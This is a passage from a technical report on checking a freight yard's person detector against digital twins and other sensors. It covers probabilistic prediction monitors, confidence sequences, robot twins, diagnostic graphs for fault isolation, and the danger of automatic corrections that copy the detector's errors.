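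Residuals suit quantities such as position, but other predictions concern a choice, such as whether a worker waiting at the edge of the lane will cross before the tug passes. If a model puts the chance of crossing at 0.7, neither outcome proves it wrong, so checking its accuracy requires many predictions.

Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, developed a monitor for models of this kind. Engineers often use such a model to prove that a system is safe, and the proof is worth little if the model doesn't match reality. Before each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next state. The monitor then observes the actual next state and scores the prediction. One of the scores it can use is the *Brier score*:

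*s* = Σ (*p*(*x*) − *o*(*x*))²,

where *p*(*x*) is the predicted probability of state *x*, and *o*(*x*) is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for all others. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The table shows the scores for four models if the true chance of crossing is 0.7.

| Predicted chance of crossing | Score if the worker crosses | Score if the worker waits | Expected score |
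|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |

Under a *proper* scoring rule, the correct model has the best expected score, so a model can't improve its expected score by being vaguer or more confident than the true probabilities justify.

#### The running average and its interval

After each observation, the monitor updates the average score:

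*A*ₜ = ((*t* − 1)*A*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ) / *t*,

where *t* is the number of observations so far. Scores of 0.18, 0.98 and 0.18 give averages of 0.18, 0.58 and 0.45. The algorithms printed in *Alignment Monitoring* lack the outer brackets, so a programmer who copies them literally will add each new score without dividing it by *t*.

The average is only an estimate, because it depends on which outcomes happened to occur. An ordinary 95% confidence interval covers the true value with 95% probability at one moment chosen in advance. A monitor checks the estimate after every observation, which gives it many more chances to be wrong. Henzinger and colleagues therefore use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value from the first observation onwards.

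The method comes from *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018). It divides the monitoring into ever longer periods, measured by how much variation has accumulated, and gives each period a share of the permitted 5% error. The interval is *A*ₜ ± *ε*, with

*ε* = (√(2.13*Ng* + 1.76*r*²*g*²) + 1.33*rg*) / *t*,

*g* = 2 ln(π(1 + ln *N*)/√6) + ln(2/δ).

Here *r* is the range of the score (2 for the Brier score), δ is the permitted error (0.05), and *N* is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the previous average, or 1 if that sum is less than 1. *Alignment Monitoring* prints ln *N* instead of 1 + ln *N*, which would require taking the logarithm of zero when *N* is 1.

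For the correct model in the table, the interval would be about ±0.41 after 100 crossings, ±0.07 after 1,000 and ±0.02 after 10,000. An ordinary interval would be about ±0.02 after 1,000. The first interval is wider because it has to stay valid even if testers look at the results at any time and stop whenever the evidence is sufficient.

The guarantee needs few assumptions. The score must have known limits, and each true probability must be settled before the model makes its prediction. The probabilities may change from one step to the next, so the monitor can average scores from quiet nights and busy mornings together. But early good results dilute later bad ones, as in Rhodes-Leader and Nelson's test. If the expected score rises from 0.42 to 0.50 after 10,000 crossings, the average is still only about 0.43 after another 1,000. The operator could avoid this by restarting the monitor every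 week.

#### Comparing two models

An average score of 0.42 doesn't show whether a model is right. A model that predicts 0.9 when the true chance is 0.75 also has an expected score of 0.42. Some situations are harder to predict than others, so the score needs a baseline.

The *differential* version of the monitor runs two models on the same observations and averages the difference between their scores. If the whole interval for that average is below zero, the first model is better, and if it is above zero, the second is. The operator might compare a new model of the yard with last year's, or with one that gives every outcome the same probability, which a model must beat to be useful for checking anything.

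*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) introduced this kind of comparison and tried it on forecasts of 25,165 baseball games from the website FiveThirtyEight and Las Vegas betting odds. The two performed so similarly that it took about 10,000 games for the interval to show that the betting odds had been better on average.

Henzinger and colleagues tested their version on eight standard examples of Markov chains, models in which the next state depends only on the current one. When they inverted the probabilities, so that the rarest transitions became the most likely, the monitor needed an average of 29 to 52 observations to identify the true model as better, depending on the example. When they only added a little noise to the probabilities, it needed 71 to 105 observations in five examples and produced no verdict within 1,000 in the other three. Speed is no obstacle, since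 each observation took about 0.20 milliseconds to process with 10 possible outcomes and 0.26 milliseconds with a million, on an Apple M2 Pro.

The number of observations needed could be a limitation. Telling the 0.7 model from the 0.5 model would take about 1,400 crossings by the formula above, with the doubled range that the differential version uses. That would take a week in a yard with 200 such crossings a day. The monitor is therefore suitable for detecting that a model has become outdated, but too slow for stopping a tug.

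#### Giving some predictions more weight

A third version multiplies each score by the importance of the prediction and of the outcome. In one example from Henzinger and colleagues, the system sometimes leaves a safe group of states, but the model wrongly rules this out. They gave departures from the group full weight and other outcomes a weight of 0.05, and the monitor exposed the error sooner than the unweighted version did. In another example, the model was wrong only about states that didn't affect the property of interest. The unweighted monitor flagged this error, but the weighted one correctly did not. In both cases the weighted interval narrowed more slowly.

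The yard's operator could give full weight to workers near the lane when a tug is approaching, and almost none to people beside the far fence. This serves the same purpose as masking the elevator's idle periods. But someone has to choose the weights, and Henzinger and colleagues have no systematic method for deriving them from a safety requirement. If the weights depend on the full history, the monitor has to store all of it, whereas the basic version stores only three numbers.

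### What a camera does not show

Alignment monitoring assumes that the monitor can fully observe each state, and Henzinger and colleagues leave partly observed states to future work. A camera doesn't meet this condition, because it can't see behind containers and its detector misses people in plain view. The monitor's record of what happened next also comes from the same list that it is supposed to check.

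Suppose workers at the edge of the lane cross 70% of the time, and the detector misses 5% of those who cross. The monitor then records crossings 66.5% of the time, so a model that predicts 0.665 gets a slightly better expected score than one that predicts the true 0.7. If low sun hides everyone in a corner of the yard from the detector, the best-scoring model would predict that the corner is empty. A good score therefore shows that the model predicts what the detector will report, which matches what people will do only as far as the detector is right.

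Like PerceMon's rules, residuals can't reveal a person who was never on the list, because that person produces no residual. Prediction is better at revealing sudden changes, such as when a worker walking along the lane vanishes with no container nearby to hide them.

A *hidden Markov model* describes the true state and the observation separately. One set of probabilities describes how the state changes, and another gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) builds monitors on such models and allows for uncertainty in the first set by giving each probability a lower and an upper limit.

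For example, suppose a worker behind a container has a 10% chance of stepping into the lane in the next second, and the detector misses 5% of people but never reports someone who isn't there. If it reports nobody, the chance that the worker is in the lane is 0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9), or about 0.6%. If the operator knows only that the chance of stepping out is between 5% and 30%, the result is between about 0.3% and 2.1%. A cautious monitor would use the upper figure. The miss rate still has to be measured in a test with ground truth.

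### Twins as watchdogs for mobile robots

Two studies from Aarhus University applied this kind of check to a real robot, the Turtlebot3 Burger, which has two driven wheels, a lidar that measures distance in 360 directions, and a small onboard computer. The twin runs in the cloud, where it has more computing power, and exchanges messages with the robot.

Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty*, specified three properties for the twin to monitor:

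- The robot's braking distance must not exceed the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead.
- The speed expected from the turning wheels must not exceed the robot's actual speed by more than a set tolerance.
- A lidar reading must not differ sharply from the readings on both sides of it, since a real obstacle should appear in several neighbouring directions.

They tested only the second. The robot drove over a yoga mat with objects underneath, at commanded speeds between 0.015 and 0.1 m/s. Without the twin, it got stuck on the first bump after about 100 seconds, got free when the commanded speed returned to 0.1 m/s at about 250 seconds, and then got stuck again for the rest of the run. With the twin, which raised the commanded speed whenever the robot fell behind, the robot got over the bumps.

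Betzer and colleagues report a 41% improvement in the mean squared difference between expected and actual speed, which fell from 0.0017 to 0.0010. This corresponds to a 23% drop in the typical difference, from about 0.041 to 0.032 m/s. The demonstration is useful, but it covers only one property and one kind of terrain. The correction would also be a bad idea in the yard, where a tug moving more slowly than its wheels are turning may be pushing against something.

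The most useful result for checking an internal representation is that the check depended on how the actual speed was estimated. The robot estimates its position with a program that builds a map while locating the robot in it. The first such program considered, gmapping, uses wheel rotation as well as lidar. When the wheels spun but the robot stood still, gmapping reported movement, so the expected and actual speeds agreed and both were wrong. Another program, hector, uses only lidar and correctly showed that the robot was stationary, apart from some noise. Changing the source of the actual speed therefore removed the common-cause error from the comparison.

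#### Filling in missing sensor data

The second study, *A Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Analysis and Mitigation for Autonomous Robots* (Boudjadar and Frasheri, 2025), extended the twin to cope with a blocked lidar. If a reading is missing or implausible, the twin takes the last valid one and subtracts the distance the robot has travelled since. An obstacle 2 metres straight ahead should be 1.8 metres away after the robot has driven 0.2 metres towards it. The twin also calculates the robot's actual speed from how quickly the distance to a fixed obstacle shrinks.

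Five monitors then check the completed data. They cover the distance to obstacles, the gap between expected and actual speed, the lidar's range of 0.14 to 3.5 metres, the change between successive readings, and the agreement between neighbouring readings. If any check fails, the twin sends the robot corrected lidar data, a new speed, or both.

Boudjadar and Frasheri tested the robot on a spongy floor and a steep slope, and reported that the twin dealt with 70% of the problems in time. The twin usually responded in 0.143 to 0.2 seconds, within the robot's 0.2-second cycle, but sometimes took as long as 0.25 seconds, too late for that cycle. Most of the delay came from communication. In the yard, where a tug and a person can approach each other at 3.5 m/s, the gap between them can shrink by almost 0.9 metres in 0.25 seconds.

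Both the reconstruction and one of the checks assume that nothing but the robot moves. The fourth monitor flags a reading as an error if it changes between scans by more than the distance the robot could have travelled. At its top speed of 0.22 m/s, the robot travels about 4 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, while a person walks 30 centimetres, so the monitor would flag a correct measurement of a walking person. If a person stepped in front of the robot while its lidar was blocked, the reconstructed data would still show free space there. The assumption is reasonable for a robot alone in a laboratory, but a twin for the yard would have to mark the blocked directions as unknown.

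### Comparing what a system and its twin have learned

Some systems change their behaviour as they gain experience. A tug might learn that people rarely step out beside bay 4 and slow down less there. A twin with the tug's original settings would then predict the wrong speed, even if it had every person and container in the right place.

Zhang, Bahsoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Equivalence in Digital Twins of Intelligent Systems*, propose comparing the learned information, or *knowledge*, as well as the current state. The twin contains a virtual copy of the system's software, with the same rules for learning and deciding. The original and the copy are *knowledge equivalent* if they would choose the same action whatever they perceived:

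π(*p*, *k*) = π(*p*, *k*′) for every perception *p*,

where π is the rule for choosing an action, *k* the system's knowledge and *k*′ the twin's.

Nobody can test every possible perception, so Zhang and colleagues suggest two substitutes. The first measures the distance between the system's stored knowledge and the twin's, so the knowledge must be in numerical form. The second measures how many of their chosen actions differ, although the printed formula for this "deviation" counts the matching actions instead. If either measure exceeds a threshold, the twin receives a new copy of the system's state and knowledge.

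#### The camera drones

In the case study, drones with cameras track moving objects. Some objects are important at any given time, and at least two drones should watch each important one. A drone that finds an important object asks others for help, starting with those it has recently worked with. Its knowledge is a table of numbers, one for each pair of drones. A pair's number rises by 1 when both drones watch the same important object and shrinks by 10% at every time step.

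Zhang and colleagues used simulation rather than real drones. They ran two copies of a simulator, one as the physical world and the other as its twin, and introduced differences between them. For example, objects in the "physical" copy drifted 3 degrees to the left, while the twin predicted that they would go straight. In some runs, the twin had only a rough estimate of where unobserved objects were. In others, the random choices differed between the two copies.

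The first experiment tested whether updating the drones' knowledge in the twin improves its predictions of how well the drones will cover the objects. In all six starting layouts, the twin's later predictions were most accurate, averaged over 300 runs, when it received the drones' current knowledge along with their positions. They were less accurate when the twin kept the old knowledge or erased it.

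The second experiment compared ways of deciding when to update. Frequent updates keep the twin accurate but take computing time. Zhang and colleagues tried many thresholds for each method and scored the resulting trade-offs from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Comparing knowledge beat comparing positions in 11 of 12 scenarios, but the largest difference was about 0.015. The advantage was clearest when the twin had to be very accurate. When larger errors were acceptable, comparing positions was sometimes as good or better. Comparing actions did worst in the six scenarios where they tested all three methods, but it needed far less memory. The table of pairs grows from 45 entries for 10 drones to 105 for 15.

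Knowledge comparison requires fewer updates because it ignores differences that don't affect the task. In one case, comparing positions triggered an update because the drones were in different places in the two simulators, even though two drones were following the object in both. This resembles Law's test of whether a model leads to similar decisions. In the yard, if the twin places a worker 0.3 metres from their true position but the tug would brake at the same moment anyway, an update can wait.

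The yard's operator could use the method to keep a twin of the tugs' software up to date, so that its predictions of where the tugs will slow down remain useful. The method can't replace a check of the detector's list, because a twin that works from the same list has the same omissions. The twin that Khaled and colleagues filled with a car's own detections has the same limitation.

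## Finding the source of a mismatch and responding to it

Whichever monitor the yard's operator uses, an alarm shows only that two accounts of the yard differ. Suppose the radio tags place a worker in the main lane and the detector's list shows nobody there. The fault may lie in the camera, its calibration, the detector, a clock or the tags, or someone may have put down a container that hides the worker. The pattern of mismatches over the next few hours often narrows the choice:

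| Possible source | Typical pattern | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| camera, such as a dirty lens | people go missing in one part of the image | the live picture |
| calibration, such as a tilted mast | everyone is displaced, and more so at a distance | the painted marks on the ground |
| detector | people in certain postures or clothes go missing | the stored images of those people |
| clock | walking people are displaced, standing people are not | a colleague who walks and then stops |
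| reference, such as a vest on a fence post | one tag never moves | the place where the tag should be |
| change in the site | people vanish and reappear at the same edge | the yard itself |

These patterns are clues, but real faults can make them harder to recognize. Possenti and colleagues list vibration and temperature changes among the causes of poor calibration, so a displacement may come and go during the day. Software can also drop frames or deliver them in the wrong order, which may look like a detector weakness. Faults can also combine, as when a cracked lens lets in moisture and the condensation scatters the light.

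### Why a third source helps

When the tags and the list disagree, comparing them does not show which is wrong, but the operator can decide in advance to trust one of them. Possenti and colleagues mention a method that assumes the radar has no faults and uses it to diagnose the camera and lidar. This works until the radar fails, when the method attributes the radar's errors to the other sensors.

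A third source can settle the matter without such trust. If a radar on the east mast also shows a worker in the lane, the detector is the odd one out. But this conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- At most one of the three sources is wrong.
- Two correct sources always agree within the tolerance.
- A wrong source always disagrees with a correct one.

If a visitor without a tag crouches in the lane, the detector misses them, the tag system has no record of them, and only the radar detects them. A majority vote would then wrongly classify the radar as faulty and the lane as empty.

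### The diagnostic graph

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, extend this reasoning to systems with many parts. Their *diagnostic graph* connects each possible fault to the tests that it could affect. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the system's modules, such as a camera detector or a radar, and the output of each. For every module and output, list the ways it can fail.
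2. Define tests, most of which compare two outputs. The faults that could make a test fail are its *scope*.
3. Run the tests and record which pass and which fail. This set of results is the *syndrome*.
4. Add what is already known, for example that a module has failed if its output is wrong.
5. Search for the faults that best explain the syndrome.

In the simplest version, the best explanation is the smallest one. Let *fᵢ* be 1 if fault *i* is present and 0 if it is absent. The program minimizes Σ *fᵢ* on the condition that the scope of every failed test contains at least one fault. For the yard's three sources, with one test for each pair, the results are:

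| Tests that fail | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|
| none | no fault |
| detector–tags and detector–radar | detector |
| detector–tags and tags–radar | tags |
| detector–radar and tags–radar | radar |
| detector–tags only | detector or tags |
| all three | any two of the three |

Comparing positions can easily produce a single failed test. If the tolerance is 0.5 metres and the detector places a worker at 12.0 metres, the radar at 12.4 and the tags at 12.8, only the comparison between the detector and the tags fails.

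#### Allowing for unreliable tests

Looking for the smallest explanation means treating every failed test as proof of a fault and ignoring the tests that passed. A more realistic method gives each test a probability *d* of reacting to a fault and a probability *a* of a false alarm. The probability that a test passes is then the product of one factor for each fault in its scope: (1 − *d*) if the fault is present and (1 − *a*) if it is absent. The program uses a factor graph to combine these probabilities with how common each fault is, and looks for the most probable set of faults.

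Suppose each of the yard's sources is faulty 5% of the time, *d* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.02. If only the detector–tags test fails, no fault is about 8 times as likely as a faulty detector, so the program treats the result as a false alarm. If the detector–radar test also fails, a faulty detector is about 27 times as likely as no fault.

The tags and the radar might instead both be wrong. The formula makes this about 1,800 times less probable than a faulty detector, but only because it assumes that each fault would set off the tags–radar test independently. If both use the same wrong survey point, they agree and the test passes. The ratio then falls to about 18, and it would fall further if the calculation allowed for one mistake in the map causing both faults.

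### How many faults the tests can identify

A diagnostic graph is *k-diagnosable* if the test results always identify every fault correctly when there are at most *k* faults. The idea comes from 1960s research on computers whose processors test one another. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applied it to autonomous vehicles.

Suppose that every test compares two parts, that each part can fail in only one way, and that two faulty parts may happen to agree. A graph with *n* parts is then *k*-diagnosable if it meets three conditions:

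- *k* is at most (*n* − 1)/2, so that the healthy parts are in the majority.
- Every part takes part in at least *k* tests.
- For every whole number *q* from 0 to *k* − 1, any group of *n* − 2*k* + *q* parts shares tests with more than *q* parts outside the group.

With the detector, tags and radar, *n* is 3, so *k* can be at most 1. Each source takes part in two tests, which is enough. For *k* = 1, the last condition requires each source to share a test with at least one other, and each shares tests with two. The yard's tests can therefore identify one fault.

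Comparing the three sources can't identify two faulty ones. If the tags and radar are wrong in the same way, they match each other and both differ from the detector, which is the same pattern a faulty detector would produce. The guarantee covers at most (*n* − 1)/2 faults among *n* sources, so with only two sources it covers none.

Adding sources helps only if the operator also adds tests. Five sources with a test for every pair can identify two faults. In the 2020 paper's example, five processors form a ring and each tests only the next, so the tests are guaranteed to identify only one fault. A faulty processor may wrongly report its neighbour as faulty, and the results can then look the same as if both were faulty.

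The guarantee also depends on the quality of the tests. If a test can pass when only one of the two parts is faulty, the guarantee drops to zero, because every test might pass while something is wrong. For example, a test that compares only the number of objects can pass when the detector misses a worker and reports a phantom elsewhere, because the total is still right.

### Results with Baidu's Apollo

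The 2022 study tested the method in a simulator on version 7 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The graph covered the camera, lidar and radar detectors and a program that merges their lists of detected objects. Eighteen tests compared the four lists in pairs, checking for missed or phantom objects, position differences of at least 2.5 metres, and different object classes. The ten scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, an overturned truck and two turkeys on the road, at different times of day and in rain and fog.

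Antonante and colleagues collected 1,650 syndromes, used most of them for training, and kept 165 for the final test. They also tried two simple rules. When two lists differ, one rule marks both as faulty, while the other uses a fixed ranking to mark the less reliable one. The table shows how often each method was right.

| Method | Faults in lists | Faults in modules | All faults | Whether any fault exists |
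|---|---|---|---|---|
| most probable faults | 96.7% | 83.0% | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| smallest set of faults | 93.7% | 83.2% | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| best neural network | 96.5% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 76.7% |
| mark the less reliable source | 94.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| mark both sources | 89.1% | 72.1% | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The paper's text gives 96.7% as the best method's overall accuracy, but its detailed results give that figure only for faults in the lists. The overall figure is 93.3%, less than one percentage point better than the fixed ranking, which was better than the best method at identifying faulty modules. Accuracy also looks high partly because most possible faults are absent at any moment. The most probable explanation included only 67% of the faults present, although 85% of the faults it reported were real.

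The last column shows the drawback of allowing for false alarms. A program that can dismiss a failed test will sometimes dismiss a real fault, as in the yard example with one failed test. Antonante and colleagues therefore recommend a simpler rule for deciding whether any part has failed and the factor graph for finding out which one. The factor graph needed less than a millisecond per syndrome, so speed is not a problem.

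The number of faults the Apollo graph is certain to identify depends on the assumptions about its tests. It is five if the tests always react to a fault, three if two faulty lists can agree, and zero under the weaker assumption used in the smallest-set program.

In an extra scenario, a deer crossed the road and the camera's detector missed it. The radar detected the deer, so the test comparing the camera and radar failed, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. In ten more runs in different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

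But the first alarm ended as the car came closer, because the deer left the radar's field of view and the camera and lidar both failed to detect it. Their lists agreed, so no test failed and the monitor showed no fault until the deer was back in the radar's view. A tug in the yard should therefore not speed up again just because an alarm has ended. It should wait until a source with a view of the spot shows that it is clear.

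#### Diagnosis without extra sensors

Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) replace the extra sensors with predictions in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*. They simulated a spacecraft that uses one camera to find its position near an asteroid. For each of three faults (fast relative motion, a damaged lens, and too little visible detail), a program predicts the results of six checks, such as how many known points appear in the image and how sharp it is. The program then compares these predictions with the actual results and updates the probability of each fault.

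When two faults would produce similar results, the spacecraft turns in a way that makes their predicted results differ more. All the methods in the study identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. With mild faults, only the version that chose its movements to tell faults apart was right in all three cases. The method assumes that only one fault occurs at a time.

The yard's camera can't turn, but the operator can change the scene instead by having a colleague carry a tag and a satellite receiver past the spot where the mismatch occurred. If the list and the receiver agree but the tag's position is 2 metres off, the tag system is the likely source.

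### Locating a fault inside the twin

When the evidence suggests that the reference is wrong, the operator still has to find out which part. *A Model-Based Approach for Monitoring and Diagnosing Digital Twin Discrepancies* (Hosseinkhani, Leucker and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that traces errors backwards through the connections between components. The method assumes only that a working component with correct inputs produces a correct output, so it needs no model of how each component works. If an output is wrong, either the component is faulty or one of its inputs is wrong, and the same reasoning applies to whatever produced that input.

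The paper's example is a tent with three heated zones and four temperature sensors, A to D. The twin controls the heaters and should keep every zone above 20°C. A monitor on each sensor raises an alarm if the temperature is too low and has not risen by at least 5% in 42 seconds.

A feedback loop makes it harder to trace a mismatch to its source. The heaters warm the air, the sensors measure it, and the controllers use the measurements to switch the heaters, so every component is indirectly an input to every other. Under the basic rule, all of them would be possible sources of the mismatch. Hosseinkhani and colleagues solve this by adding time steps. A heater that is on now affects the temperature only at the next step, and two steps were enough for the example.

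They then made sensor B report 25°C constantly. The controllers for two zones average B's reading with that of a neighbouring sensor, so a neighbour at 15°C still gives an average of 20°C, and the heating stays off. The monitors on sensors A and C raised alarms, although both sensors were working. The monitor on B raised none, because 25°C is an acceptable temperature.

The program returned several explanations that fit these alarms, including:

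- sensor B is faulty;
- sensors A and C are both faulty;
- heater 3 and sensor A are both faulty.

The explanation with one fault is correct here, but the program does not choose it. Someone still has to measure the temperature beside sensor B. The physical tent was also simulated, so the example shows that the reasoning works but not how often it would find a fault in a real building.

The yard's twin has no such loop between its tags and its map. A tag's signal passes through a reader, a clock correction and a conversion to map coordinates before the twin shows a position. If there is a monitor after each stage, an operator who sees good readings before the conversion and wrong positions after it can look for the fault in the conversion.

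### Choosing a response

A tug can't wait for a diagnosis when a person may be in front of it. The safest rule is to act as if the person is there whenever either source shows one within stopping distance, and to find the cause afterwards. But reacting this way to every mismatch would cause many needless stops, because a mismatch beside the far fence doesn't affect the tug.

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a way to tell which mismatches matter. Once a monitor has identified a failure, a program constructs an alternative scene, for example one that includes the object the camera missed. It then predicts how both scenes will develop if the vehicle keeps to its plan, and estimates

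P(*B* > *θ* | *A* ≤ *θ*),

where *A* is the danger in the scene as the vehicle perceives it, *B* the danger in the alternative scene, and *θ* the acceptable limit. This is the chance that the alternative is too dangerous given that the perceived scene looks safe. The program raises an alarm if even a cautious estimate of this chance exceeds 90%.

The team built 100 simulated driving scenarios with errors such as missed or phantom obstacles and wrong speeds, and 24 of them ended in a collision. With its best settings, the method raised an alarm in 22 of those 24, on average 4.72 seconds before impact. It also raised an alarm in 5 of the 76 scenarios without a collision. A method that assumed the worst behaviour from everyone on the road warned of 23 collisions but raised 71 false alarms.

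These results depend on knowing the failure. The team assumed it had already been identified and created the alternative scenes by adding small random errors to the true scene, so the experiment did not further test the diagnostic graph. Each calculation also took about 0.29 seconds, during which a tug and a person walking towards it come a metre closer. For the yard, a fixed rule based on the stopping distance is faster and probably good enough.

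After the immediate danger has passed, the operator has several options:

| Response | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| slow down or stop | works before anyone knows the cause | costs time |
| ignore one source | work can continue | leaves fewer sources to check the rest |
| hand over to a person | can deal with causes that nobody foresaw | too slow for an approaching tug |
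| update the reference | removes the mismatch if the site has changed | can make the reference wrong |
| retrain the detector | corrects a weakness that keeps recurring | takes longest and needs new tests |

Slowing down is often enough. Halving the speed from 2 m/s to 1 m/s reduces the distance at which a tug must detect a person from 8.25 to 4.75 metres, by the same calculation as before. A lower speed is suitable when a position at medium range is in doubt, but the tug must stop if there may be a person closer than that.

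Ignoring a source makes sense when the diagnosis is clear, as with a broken camera lens. But it leaves the yard with two sources instead of three, so if those two disagree, the operator can't identify which one is wrong. The operator should therefore also lower the tugs' speed and set a deadline for the repair. If the ignored source is the detector, the tugs also need another list of people, and the tags alone would leave out every visitor.

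A supervisor can recognize a vest on a fence post at a glance, even if no program was designed to do so. But if the supervisor takes 10 seconds to respond, a tug at full speed and a person walking towards it could close a 35-metre gap in that time, so the tug should stop before it sends a request for help. The supervisor needs the camera's picture as well as the twin's display, because a person missing from the twin is also missing from its display.

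The operator should update the reference when a check on site confirms that the yard has changed, and retrain the detector when it repeatedly fails on the same kind of person or object. For example, if 30 of the 40 misses confirmed in a month involve crouching workers, the operator should collect images of crouching workers for retraining. People should label these images by eye, because a detector trained on labels taken straight from the reference learns the reference's mistakes.

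### Corrections that copy the system's error

A program can update the twin automatically whenever it differs from the latest data. Hosseinkhani and colleagues did this for their tent. When the twin's predictions drift too far from the measured temperatures, a program searches for simulation settings that fit the measurements better, which reduces the difference. Mertens and Denil re-estimated their crane's maximum speed in a similar way.

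Adjusting the twin to fit the measurements is useful if the twin is wrong and the measurements are right. Hosseinkhani and colleagues tested the drifting twin and the stuck sensor separately, but a real building could have both. If the program adjusted the twin to fit sensor B, the twin would predict that the tent stays at 25°C without much heating, and the mismatch would disappear even though the people inside were still cold.

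In the yard, the danger is greatest if the correction uses the detector's own list. Suppose the camera's mast has tilted and the list places people 0.6 metres too far away, which is more than the 0.5 metres allowed. The reference is accurate at first, so the monitor finds a difference of 0.6 metres. Each night, a program moves the reference a tenth of the way towards the list:

| Nights | Error in the list | Error in the reference | Difference |
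|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 m | 0 | 0.60 m |
| 7 | 0.60 m | 0.31 m | 0.29 m |
| 14 | 0.60 m | 0.46 m | 0.14 m |
| 28 | 0.60 m | 0.57 m | 0.03 m |

After two weeks the difference is below 0.15 metres, the threshold at which the operator's rule accepts the list as certainly within tolerance, but the list is as wrong as it was on the first night. The correction has introduced a common-cause error that later comparisons between the two cannot reveal.

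People the detector misses can disappear from the reference even faster. If the program deletes anyone the detector has not listed for five seconds, a missed worker will soon be absent from both the reference and the detector's list. An automatic update of a rendered view can cause a similar problem by making a collapsed person part of the view.

The operator can prevent this by making every correction depend on evidence that did not come from the detector, such as the painted marks or a new survey. The program should leave the reference unchanged while the cause of a mismatch is unknown. It should also limit the total correction since the last survey as well as each step, because no nightly step in the example exceeds 6 centimetres. The operator should keep the old version of the reference and use a later survey to check whether the update brought the reference closer to the yard or only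 closer to the list.

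## What agreement with a twin cannot show

Suppose the yard's operator builds the reference from separate sensors, surveys it regularly, corrects it only from independent evidence, and then runs the tugs for a month without a mismatch. This supports the claim that the detector's list and the reference matched in everything both can represent, in the situations that arose. That is narrower than the claim that the list represents the yard correctly, and better engineering can close only part of the gap.

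### Things that neither side has a category for

Suppose a visitor walks down the main lane holding a large sheet of plywood in front of them. The camera records a moving board with feet under it, but the detector, which was trained on pictures of uncovered people, lists nothing. The visitor has no tag, so the reference shows nobody either. A hired scissor lift could also go unreported if the detector has no class for it and the twin contains only the yard's own vehicles. These omissions can happen when every sensor works and the object is in plain view, unlike a common-cause error such as glare.

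The detector may be confident even when it is wrong. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, placed chairs, buckets and other objects on quiet roads and recorded them with lidar. A network trained on ordinary traffic labelled a chair as "other-vehicle" with high certainty. The best of five methods for flagging unfamiliar objects had an average precision of only about 5%. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised this to 61%, partly by training on road surfaces with artificial bumps. But that score is for individual lidar points, and their method found only about 26% of whole objects. One earlier method found at least as many, but with far more false alarms.

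It is more dependable to check whether something is there without identifying it, as the lidar certificate also does. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perception Simplex* that a vehicle avoids every collision if it stays out of the area that obstacles occupy, whatever those obstacles are. Their program works up each vertical column of lidar points and calculates the slope from one point to the next. On flat ground the slope is close to zero. Where it changes by more than a threshold, such as 10 degrees, the program reports an obstacle. This rule is simple enough for them to prove which obstacles it always finds.

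For example, suppose a tug has a lidar 2 metres above the ground with beams 1 degree apart. At a distance of 10 metres, neighbouring beams hit an upright surface about 0.18 metres apart. Anything at least 0.36 metres tall therefore reflects two beams, which is enough to guarantee detection. The plywood and a crouching worker are both tall enough. Someone lying flat may reflect only one beam, and detection then depends on the exact angle. The proof excludes thin sheets seen edge-on and some very shiny, dark or transparent surfaces. Dense fog can also reduce the lidar's range by a factor of 100.

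The monitor can then subtract everything that the map, the list or the tags account for. The tug should keep as far from the remaining *unexplained occupied space* as from a person. The shuttle-like system in *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) similarly labels lidar clusters that match no detection as "unknown objects" and tracks them. For sites with only cameras, *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) presents a model that estimates the probability that any chosen area is empty.

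The operator may want to give this check some of the main system's outputs so that the vehicle doesn't stop for every object beside the lane. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove that the check can use lane detection without losing its protection against missed obstacles, if lane detection is correct and separate from the obstacle detector. The check can't safely use an output that the obstacle detector also depends on, because one error could then cause errors in both. Their guarantee assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, so it doesn't cover a person walking towards a tug.

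Even a check without object classes looks only for solid objects above the ground, so it would not report an open inspection pit. Behaviour can also fall outside a system's categories. In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, the car's radar detected the pedestrian about 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software changed its classification of her several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Investigators said the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (reported in Fortune, 2019). A twin built on the assumption that people cross only at marked crossings could have made the same wrong prediction.

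### How much a run of agreement proves

If the detector misses a person with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

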